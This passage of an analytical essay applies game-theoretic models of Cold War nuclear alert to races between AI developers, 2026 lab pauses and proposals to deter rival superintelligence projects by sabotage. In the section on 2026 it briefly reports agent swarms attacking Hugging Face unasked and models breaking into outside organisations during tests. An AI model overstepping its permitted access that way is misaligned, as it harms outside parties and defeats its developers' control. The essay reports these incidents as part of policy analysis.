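Jervis blamed arms races partly on leaders who did not understand the security dilemma. If two rational governments both know they are in a stag hunt, they should be able to cooperate. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed how even rational governments can fail to cooperate when neither knows exactly how keen the other is to arm. Schelling's 1958 model had left out this kind of uncertainty.

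In their game, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each has its own cost of building, *c*, which covers political and moral reluctance as well as money, so a government with a low *c* is keen to arm. Each knows its own cost, but knows only how likely each possible cost is for the other. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gets *μ* − *c* and the other loses *d*.

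If the other side will build with probability *p*, building is worth (1 − *p*)*μ* − *c* and holding back is worth −*pd*. A government should therefore build when

*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that *d* is larger than any possible cost, so every government would build if it were certain that the other would. They also assume that the two governments' costs are unrelated, and they focus mainly on cases where *μ* is small, so that very few governments would build whatever the other did.

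In an invented case, *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.4 and the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. A government whose cost is below 0.4 will build whatever the other does, and there is a 5 percent chance of facing one. Both governments know this, so each must allow for at least a 5 percent chance that the other will build. Building is then worthwhile for any government with a cost up to 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.88. That covers 11 percent of possible governments, so each must now allow for at least an 11 percent chance, and so on.

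| Round of reasoning | Chance that the other side builds, at least | Building pays if the cost is below | Share of possible governments that build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 percent | 0.40 | 5 percent |
| 2 | 5 percent | 0.88 | 11 percent |
| 3 | 11 percent | 1.46 | 18 percent |
| 4 | 18 percent | 2.15 | 27 percent |
| 5 | 27 percent | 2.98 | 37 percent |
| 6 | 37 percent | 3.97 | 50 percent |
| 7 | 50 percent | 5.17 | 65 percent |
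| 8 | 65 percent | 6.60 | 82 percent |
| 9 | 82 percent | 8.32 | All |

These rounds are steps in an argument that each government can work through on the first day, before either builds anything. Both then build, although 95 percent of possible governments would most prefer that neither did. Lowering *μ* to 0.08, so that only 1 percent would build regardless, lengthens the argument to 15 rounds but doesn't change the result.

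The doubt spreads only if there are enough governments at each level of keenness to frighten the next keenest into building. Baliga and Sjöström write this condition as *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less. If hardly any governments had costs between 0.4 and 0.88, the second round would add almost none, and the chance of building would stay near 5 percent.

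Reducing the harm of being caught without the weapon also stops the spread. If *d* were 5 instead of 10, some governments would hold back even if they were certain that the other would build, and the share that builds would settle at about 12 percent. Secure submarines should have roughly this effect. The model therefore gives the claim its best theoretical support, but its prediction of when governments should be able to escape the trap also matches Jervis's.

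### What talking can fix

Baliga and Sjöström then let each government send a friendly or a hostile message before it decides whether to build. If governments that would build regardless are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which these messages reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing. This holds even though the messages commit nobody to anything and every government has a reason to claim to be peaceful, since it would like the other to hold back.

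Exchanging messages works because governments that are fairly keen to build care most about doing the same as the other side. They send the hostile message. If both sides send it, each learns that the other is willing to hold back, and neither builds. If one message is hostile and the other friendly, both build. Reluctant governments send the friendly message, and so do very aggressive ones, to deceive them. After two friendly messages, reluctant governments still hold back, because doubt can no longer spread through the fairly keen governments, which would have sent the hostile message.

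Talk has two limits that matter for high alert. Baliga and Sjöström say it cannot solve a problem caused by a faulty warning system, since a sincere promise not to attack doesn't make the system more reliable. Talk is also useless if striking first brings a large gain, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) casts doubt on applying their 2004 model to war itself. It finds that expecting aggression makes a side more aggressive only when conflict would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the side more cautious. Nuclear war would do enormous harm, so fear should usually have made leaders hesitate to attack, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962. The 2004 model of spreading doubt fits the decision to build missiles or keep them ready better than the decision to launch them.

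### Risk as a way to apply pressure

All these models assume that both governments want to be rid of the danger. Schelling described how a government could instead use it, by making what he called a "threat that leaves something to chance". He compared two nuclear powers to climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because he would fall too. But one of them can step closer to the edge, or dance about on loose gravel, until the other gives way. A government might likewise keep its forces on alert to press the other side to back down by raising the risk to both.

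Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, put this kind of risk into a formal model. A challenger decides whether to contest something that a defender holds, and the defender decides whether to fight. Both know all the payoffs, and neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over the prize, but a conventional war between them might become nuclear by accident. If *n* is the rate at which such accidents happen, *α* sets how fast the war ends by ordinary means, and *p* is the defender's chance of winning, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

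*n* / (*n* + *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*))).

If *n* is 0.2 and *α* is 1 (numbers chosen for illustration), a war between equals has a 4.8 percent chance of ending this way. If one side is 90 percent likely to win, the war is shorter and the chance is 1.8 percent. Doubling *n* raises the chance for a war between equals to 9.1 percent.

Schram lists automated launch decisions among the factors that raise *n*, and high alert probably raises it too. A higher *n* can deter the challenger, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight. The defender may then need stronger conventional forces to be credible, and in some cases deterrence fails more often.

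Other scholars doubt that such risks work as Schelling supposed. In the roundtable *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott point out that an accident or false warning does not start a war by itself, because a leader still has to choose how to respond. They think the uncertainty comes largely from how particular people behave under stress. Joshua Rovner suggests that these threats may achieve nothing and may not be very dangerous.

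Deliberate risk explains the alerts of 1969 and 1973 fairly well, and also why Kissinger and Scowcroft wanted Moscow to be unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. It explains ordinary peacetime alert poorly, because an alert level that stays the same puts no extra pressure on the other side in a particular dispute. The Soviet Union also kept its launch procedures secret, which makes little sense if it meant to frighten anyone with them.

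### Plans to destroy the other side's missiles

A country that plans to destroy enemy missiles before they take off needs its own missiles ready, whether or not they are vulnerable. This may explain something that fear of a first strike does not. American submarines can launch within minutes too, although nobody expects an enemy to find them. A commander who only wanted to retaliate could take hours. (The vulnerable command system is a reason to send the order quickly, but the missiles need not leave quickly.)

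Jervis traced part of this to the American promise to defend Western Europe. To make the promise believable, the United States had to be able to threaten a nuclear response to a conventional invasion, and that ability also threatened a Soviet Union that only wanted to keep what it had. The strategist Herman Kahn had argued that the United States could make such a threat without being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Jervis agreed this was possible but thought the balance very hard to achieve, since governments tend to calculate conservatively.

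If war plans were the main reason for high alert, the situation again resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because each side hoped to gain by being ready when the other was not. But in that case the governments were in conflict over Europe as well as afraid of each other, and reassurance about surprise attack would not have settled that conflict. The war-plan explanation fits the American plan well, but it is harder to test on the Soviet side, where the evidence for a plan to strike first comes mostly from preparations for a European war.

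### What the armed forces wanted

A collective action problem requires each party to act sensibly in its own interest, but the United States was a collection of organizations with their own interests, including the Strategic Air Command. The command's bombers and missiles were more useful if they could launch at once, and a general who had spent his career preparing for a surprise attack was unlikely to recommend lowering the alert level. Jervis noted that peaceful governments find it especially hard to cooperate when a military-industrial complex values weapons for their own sake.

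There is some evidence that military interests helped keep forces on high alert. Planners at the Strategic Air Command favoured launch on warning in 1968, although McNamara had been rejecting it for years, and commanders reshaped Nixon's 1969 alert to suit themselves. But civilians such as Harold Brown and Kissinger also supported launch on warning, and the bombers came off alert in 1991 within a day of a presidential announcement. Military interests probably kept options available and made some alerts more dangerous than civilians intended, but they don't explain why successive presidents accepted the result.

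To the extent that domestic factors explain high alert, the remedy lies within each government, and a president who controls his own generals does not need a treaty to lower the alert level.

### A benefit that might repay the risk

High alert may also have prevented a conventional war. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models a side's incentive to strike first as depending on how well the other could retaliate and on what each expects the other to do. In the model, conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has this incentive, presumably because any fighting might set off a nuclear attack. Making nuclear forces safer could therefore make conventional war more likely.

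Whether this outweighs the risk depends on how often a conventional war would become nuclear. Suppose alert causes a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of nuclear war by mistake, and reduces the yearly chance of a conventional war between the superpowers from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Alert would then prevent as much nuclear risk as it creates if one in 50 such wars became nuclear. It would prevent five times as much as it creates if one in ten did, and half as much if one in 100 did.

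Nobody knows how much nuclear weapons affect the outcomes of crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that studies have variously found a large effect, a small one and none, partly because crises follow different logics. If so, there may be no single effect to measure.

If high alert kept the peace in Europe, both governments may have been better off with it. They would then have had no collective action problem, because no alternative would have been better for both. This objection is strongest for nuclear weapons in general and much weaker for launch on warning, since submarines already deterred an attack.

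### Why submarines spoil the prisoner's dilemma

The Union of Concerned Scientists' case for standing down alone seems to hold for 1980 as well. If the United States had given up launch on warning then, its submarines would still have deterred an attack, and it would have had one less way to destroy itself by mistake. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a country that holds back alone is worse off for doing so.

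The weak point in this argument is communication. Hermann reports that authorities generally agreed that a country needs both command systems and weapons that can survive an attack. A submarine that never receives an order is no use for retaliation. But the United States could improve its own communications without Soviet cooperation. Doing so was expensive, and its defence budgets for 1985 to 1989 included a major commitment to it.

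If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union already planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, so it had done roughly what the collective action problem was supposed to prevent. American officials did not know this. They may have been stuck in the bad equilibrium of an assurance game because they were wrong about Soviet plans, which would make secrecy a large part of the problem.

Each side's alert endangered the other, much as a factory's smoke harms its neighbors. But unlike a factory owner who lives upwind, a government that launched by mistake would expect retaliation, so it had a strong selfish reason to avoid the mistake. It still ignored the other country's losses. If those losses were as large as its own, ignoring them would lead it to accept about twice as much risk for the same benefit. The two governments could therefore have gained by agreeing on slower forces, even if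 each would also have gained by slowing down alone.

### The war that never happened

*The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War*, an article in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, concludes that none of the false alarms on either side posed a large danger of accidental nuclear war, though they illustrate risks inherent in both countries' war preparations. This seems right for the best-documented alarms, those of 1979, 1980 and 1983, when the officers on duty found good reasons for doubt within minutes and nobody began a launch.

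Small dangers can still add up, and we can infer surprisingly little about how large they were from the absence of a war. The table shows the chance of getting through the 66 years from 1960 to 2026 without an accidental nuclear war, assuming the same risk every year.

| Yearly chance of war | Chance of 66 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 99 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 94 percent |
| 1 percent | 52 percent |
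| 5 percent | 3 percent |

The long peace is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 percent, but only weak evidence for choosing between lower figures. Someone who initially thought 1 percent and 0.01 percent were equally likely should still give 1 percent about one chance in three. Researchers' estimates from false-alarm records cover most of this range.

Counting alarms instead of years helps only a little. NORAD evaluated 147 possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980, and none led to a launch. Even if each had independently carried a 2 percent chance of leading to a launch, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Only four of the 147 reached a threat assessment conference, far too few to show how often such a conference would go wrong. All four happened in peacetime, when officers had more reason to doubt a warning than they would in a crisis.

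### What survives

High alert almost certainly raised the chance of a launch by mistake, since a missile that takes a day to prepare cannot launch within minutes of a false warning. Launch on warning probably also raised the overall chance of nuclear war, because it added little to the deterrence that submarines already provided. Keeping bombers on alert in the late 1950s may have lowered that overall chance, because bombers that an enemy could destroy on the ground might have invited an attack.

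There is good evidence that nobody wanted a nuclear war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* finds that advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing in the United States, even when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and nobody has found a Soviet decision to start one. But governments sometimes accepted a greater risk of war to try to get their way, so "unwilling" is too strong.

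The claim that each side had good reason to stay on alert is strongest for the years before secure silos and submarines, when a country that stood down alone might have been unable to retaliate. For later years, the claim depends on fears about the command system, plans to destroy enemy missiles, and partly mistaken beliefs about the other side. Both governments could still have gained by slowing their forces together. But by the 1970s the United States could probably have made itself safer by giving up launch on warning even if the Soviet Union did not, so its decision to keep the option looks more like bad policy than a collective action problem.

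## 2013 to 2026: the nuclear example in AI safety and the race between developers

An AI developer that skips safety precautions may finish ahead of one that takes them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this as a race in which the likelihood of a disaster depends on the winner's precautions. Their model was meant for AI but could describe any technology race with a large prize for finishing first.

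### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

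A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

In the first case, there are two teams, *e* is 1, *µ* is 2, and nobody knows how capable either team is. Each has an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about half a percentage point. But it now has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels out the gain. Both teams therefore choose complete safety.

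If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams take risks because they would probably lose otherwise. Each team's best safety level is half its capability. The more capable team still wins, but the chance of disaster averages one in three.

If both capabilities are public, the stronger team can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. Suppose it leads by 0.25. If it chose a safety level of 0.4, the weaker team could overtake it by lowering its own level to 0.1 and would still have some chance of success. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.25 and wins, with a 75 percent chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is about 42 percent.

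The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

Good information kept two governments calm in Schelling's surprise-attack game, but in the AI race it is dangerous because weak teams learn that they need to gamble and leaders learn that a rival is close behind. However, knowing everyone's capability isn't always worse than knowing only one's own. With two teams, and both *e* and *µ* at 0.5, publishing both teams' capabilities lowers the chance of disaster from 78 percent to 67 percent.

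Before the teams know which of them is stronger, both would gain from an agreement on complete safety. In the two-team example, each would have a 50 percent chance of building a successful AI, compared with 29 percent if they raced knowing each other's capabilities. Once they know, the weaker team has no reason to sign, because it would lose the race and considers that as bad as a disaster. So an agreement should be easiest to reach early, or between teams that would prefer each other's success to a disaster.

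### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety mostly argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. But in one section he considers what could go wrong even if each system had a good objective. He points out that no individual wants a nuclear apocalypse, yet the United States and the Soviet Union kept their weapons on hair-trigger alert, which he thinks significantly increased the chance of a nuclear exchange. He gives overfishing, recessions and climate change as further examples of people producing results that none of them wants.

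His argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Agents with acceptable goals can make choices that add up to an outcome none of them wants.
2. AI agents will interact in ways that create such situations.
3. Giving each agent a good objective does not control how the agents' choices combine.
4. Therefore, giving every AI a good objective is not enough to make a population of AIs safe.

The conclusion is only that good objectives do not guarantee safety, not that a disaster will happen, so a single clear example would establish the first step.

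High alert is a reasonable but imperfect example. Nobody knows whether it raised the risk of war "significantly", and by the 1970s launch on warning looked more like bad policy than a collective action problem. If officials misjudged their situation, smarter agents with the same goals might have avoided the danger, and the example would give little reason to worry about very capable AIs. The late 1950s support Hendrycks's argument better, because bombers were vulnerable then and standing down alone was riskier.

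The second step depends on how people use AI agents and how those agents behave together. The nuclear case provides no evidence about this, but researchers have begun to study it in experiments.

The third step depends heavily on what it means for agents to share a goal. The American and Soviet governments each wanted their own country to be safe, so they had the same kind of goal but could still be in conflict. Agents that all want exactly the same outcome cannot be in a prisoner's dilemma, because whatever is best for one is best for all. They can still fail in an assurance game if each doubts what the others will do. Hendrycks gives the example of a seminar that ends because people stop coming when they expect few others to be there. Good objectives might therefore remove part of the problem, but we can't tell how much from the Cold War, because the two governments never shared a goal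 in this stronger sense.

Hendrycks also imagines a war in which leaders can give their AI weapons more autonomy. They see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they do, and expect certain defeat if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. He thinks rational leaders might take the risk.

Whether each side should grant autonomy depends on how bad losing control would be compared with losing the war. Suppose that the sides have even odds of winning if both grant autonomy or both refuse, and that each side that grants it adds an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, which would be a disaster for everyone. If losing control is less than five times as bad as losing the war, each side does better by granting autonomy whatever the other does. Both then face a 19 percent chance of disaster, with the same odds of victory as if both had refused. If losing control is more than 5.5 times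 as bad as defeat, each side should refuse even if the enemy does not. Hendrycks takes the worst outcome to be human extinction, so his trap requires leaders who think defeat is at least about a fifth as bad as extinction, which some leaders in a desperate war might.

He concludes that steering each AI is different from steering the system they form together, and that institutions would have to steer the system. His later textbook, The AI Safety Book, applies the same reasoning to companies and states as well as AIs.

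### What the developers did in 2026

AI companies are a more direct test of the collective action problem than nuclear missiles are. Their leaders say they want AI to be safe, and many of them think the industry is moving too fast. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the race model, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Anthropic had already proposed that a developer could lower its safeguards if another had passed a danger threshold without them. Mengesha (2026), in *The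 Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that this proposal loosened the company's commitments without limiting the harm.

In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. This can matter a lot in an assurance game, because a company that privately wants to slow down may not realise that its rivals do too.

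That month, a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic suspended some cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After further incidents in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

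On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within a year. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators, working inside the company, access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
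- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Some agreements between companies would be legally difficult, and Amodei said these needed government support.

Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model on its own (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

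Governments responded with voluntary measures. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. On 29 September several companies signed a White House accord with no legal force, in which they promised to police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors.

Competition continued through the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, counts four new Google models between mid-October and 18 November. On 19 November Anthropic went public and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Three days later, TechCrunch reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies limit their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Under30CEO's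 *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), companies would stop at an agreed score until they could monitor their models well enough.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). No incident had prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also started keeping each new model out of research on more capable successors for 14 days. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI could become relative to humans. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

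### Which game are they playing?

A company that calls for shared limits could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in both it prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a prisoner's dilemma it might then break the limits, while in an assurance game it would keep them. Observers could tell which game it was in from what it did once it was confident that its rivals were holding back, but no company has been in that position yet.

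The pauses are better evidence because they required a sacrifice. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development is a "structural tragedy" in which each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, and writes that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize". Within a year, OpenAI and Anthropic had each unilaterally paused some of their work, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that continuing is always the better choice.

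But these pauses don't show that a company could withstand a long one. OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop after its agents broke into another company, since it could lose customers or face lawsuits. Anthropic's six-week delay is more impressive because no incident forced it. Amodei called it "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would cut it by about half. But smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time.

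The evidence seems to fit the view that a company can bear the losses from a brief stop when the danger is obvious, but not those from slowing down for a year unless others join. It is unclear whether the choice to slow down for a year is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

Amodei's request for a law is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma, which requires enforcement, or an assurance game, which can require it when there are several companies. Suppose each of five companies would hold back if it were sure the others would too, but thinks each of the others is 90 percent likely to do so. It would then put the chance that all four hold back at only about 66 percent. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Amodei made a similar point, that one company that does not comply could endanger the public.

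Self-interest may also explain the companies' requests. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than startups can. Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies, which answers part of the objection, but a startup that hoped to join them would still face the cost. A company can sincerely fear the technology and also stand to gain from regulation, so Sacks's argument doesn't show that the danger is invented. It is a reason not to treat the requests themselves as proof of a collective action problem.

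### Racing as a choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that the race is a trap. They write mainly about countries racing to build AGI, AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. Supporters of racing assume that the winner could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that this assumption implies and revise its payoffs.

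| Outcome for one country | According to supporters of racing | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

They assign a lower value to a mutual race because it leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Better alignment would also not prevent some of the dangers they list, such as misuse by whoever controls the AI and a war to stop a rival from building it.

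Racing alone is less valuable because a lead in AI may not let a country dominate its rivals. The country might need to be many generations ahead, and rivals could steal its models or catch up by copying them.

On the revised payoffs, they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. A country does gain nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it loses nothing either, and it still does better by racing if its rival races. If its choice had no effect on the rival, any doubt that the rival would hold back would therefore favour racing.

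Their better argument is that each country's choice does affect the other's. If the payoffs are treated as amounts, and a rival is 80 percent likely to hold back if we do and 40 percent likely if we race, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 1.8. If the figures are 50 and 30 percent, holding back is worth 1.5 and racing 1.6. The case against racing therefore depends on how much one country's restraint influences the other, which nobody has measured. That case would be much stronger if a catastrophe were worse than a rival's victory, a possibility they leave open. A mutual race could then be the worst outcome, and holding back would never be the worse choice.

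They also doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little and talent still moved between leading labs and countries. They warned that believing in a race could start one. By late 2026 their description no longer fits the companies well, but the warning still applies to governments. In the Cold War, American officials misread a fairly patient Soviet posture as preparation for a first strike, and a government could make a similar mistake by overestimating its rival's AI programme.

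Amodei considers stopping the development of AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but he also thinks that companies can influence one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

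If this works, taking precautions can help a company compete, which the 2013 model rules out. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that this pushes its rivals to do the same. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. He also accepts that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the argument that a careful company has to stay at the front.

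### How the race differs from nuclear alert

| | Nuclear alert | Race between AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Mainly two governments | Several American companies, Chinese developers and their governments |
| What rivals can see | Missile silos and bombers, but not how long a leader would wait before launching | Released models and their test results, but not unreleased models or most precautions |
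| Time to decide | Minutes after a warning | Weeks or months before training or releasing a model |
| Who bears the loss | Both countries, including the one that launches by mistake | Largely people outside the company, unless the disaster is big enough to affect everyone |

More players make a voluntary agreement harder to keep. But the American companies, unlike the superpowers, have a government above them that can enforce the rules. Congress could require all of them to slow down together. No such authority exists over the United States and China, so the race between the two countries looks much more like nuclear alert.

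AI companies publish a great deal about what their models can do. In the 2013 model, the danger increases when rivals have this kind of information. Information about precautions is more useful for an agreement, and evaluators inside a company could provide it without revealing exactly how close its next model is to a rival's. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators have so far had less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

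Pachocki's plan would require information about capability as well. Rivals would have to trust one another's scores, and better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. The plan also does not specify the first limit. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. An agreed limit could help companies coordinate even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, because each would know what the others had promised.

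The companies also have far more time than a president facing a missile warning. They can check a rumour about a rival, consult their engineers and call the other company. The danger comes less from a single hurried decision than from many small reductions in safety, each of which seems reasonable because a competitor has just made one. Amodei's proposed waiting period resembles de-alerting missiles, since both would lengthen the time before someone can take a dangerous step. The waiting period may be easier to verify than a promise to wait longer before launching missiles, because evaluators inside a company could see whether its engineers were using a new model.

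The largest difference between the nuclear and AI cases is who bears the harm from a mistake. A government that ignored its rival's losses from a mistaken launch still had to fear retaliation, so it would accept only about twice as much risk as it should. A company that bore only a tenth of the damage from an AI accident would accept about ten times as much risk as it should. An accident that killed everyone would also kill the company's executives, but most accidents would be smaller.

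Lawsuits can make a company pay for more of the damage it causes, and Amodei wants any new law to leave the existing liability rules in place. But a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a training run would earn a company $10 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the run is a bad idea overall. But if the company is worth $500 billion, its expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it still has a reason to go ahead.

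## 2025 and 2026: threats of sabotage between rival AI programmes

The United States or China could slow the other's AI programme only by persuasion or force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) thought that force would play a large part. They expected states to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. If every state knows this, they argued, none will dare to try for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

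### How the threat would work

The argument starts from the fear that a country that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that overwhelmed everyone else, perhaps even their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no rival could rely on a promise to use superintelligence peacefully. The developer might also lose control of its AI, so even its allies would have some reason to stop it.

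The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then grow into an enormous one. A state that saw a rival start a recursion would begin with milder forms of sabotage and escalate only if those failed.

| Step | What it could involve |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Finding out what a rival is training and how far it has got |
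| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, or paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling data centres in a way the rival will notice |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at data centres or the power grid that supplies them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

The cut cables and the missiles are examples from Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate from December 2025. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

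Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend ways to keep these threats from escalating. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals panicked. Inspections would eventually replace some of the spying and help governments distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre running a chatbot.

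Despite its name, MAIM relies on a state striking before its rival finishes building an advanced AI system, whereas a nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Their point is fair but limited. Nuclear deterrence became safer when forces that could survive a first strike allowed governments to wait, and a threat of early sabotage gives governments a reason not to wait.

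### Where to draw the line

A threat works best if the other side knows what would set it off. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that nothing in AI development is as distinct as a missile launch. A developer could add chips and automate its research a little at a time, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. (They also say that a nuclear attack is easy to see coming, which is too generous given the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.)

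Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing their own successors would be obvious enough. They also think a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

The power grid is a weak comparison because nobody shuts one down as part of normal business, whereas AI developers continually automate more of their research. By the time Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, developers had moved closer to the threshold for sabotage, but at no point was it obvious that a rival should act.

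David Abecassis raised a related problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives his own views. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, so a line meant to stop dangerous research would also rule out ordinary products. He would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of those chips. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but everyone would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

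### Seeing it in time

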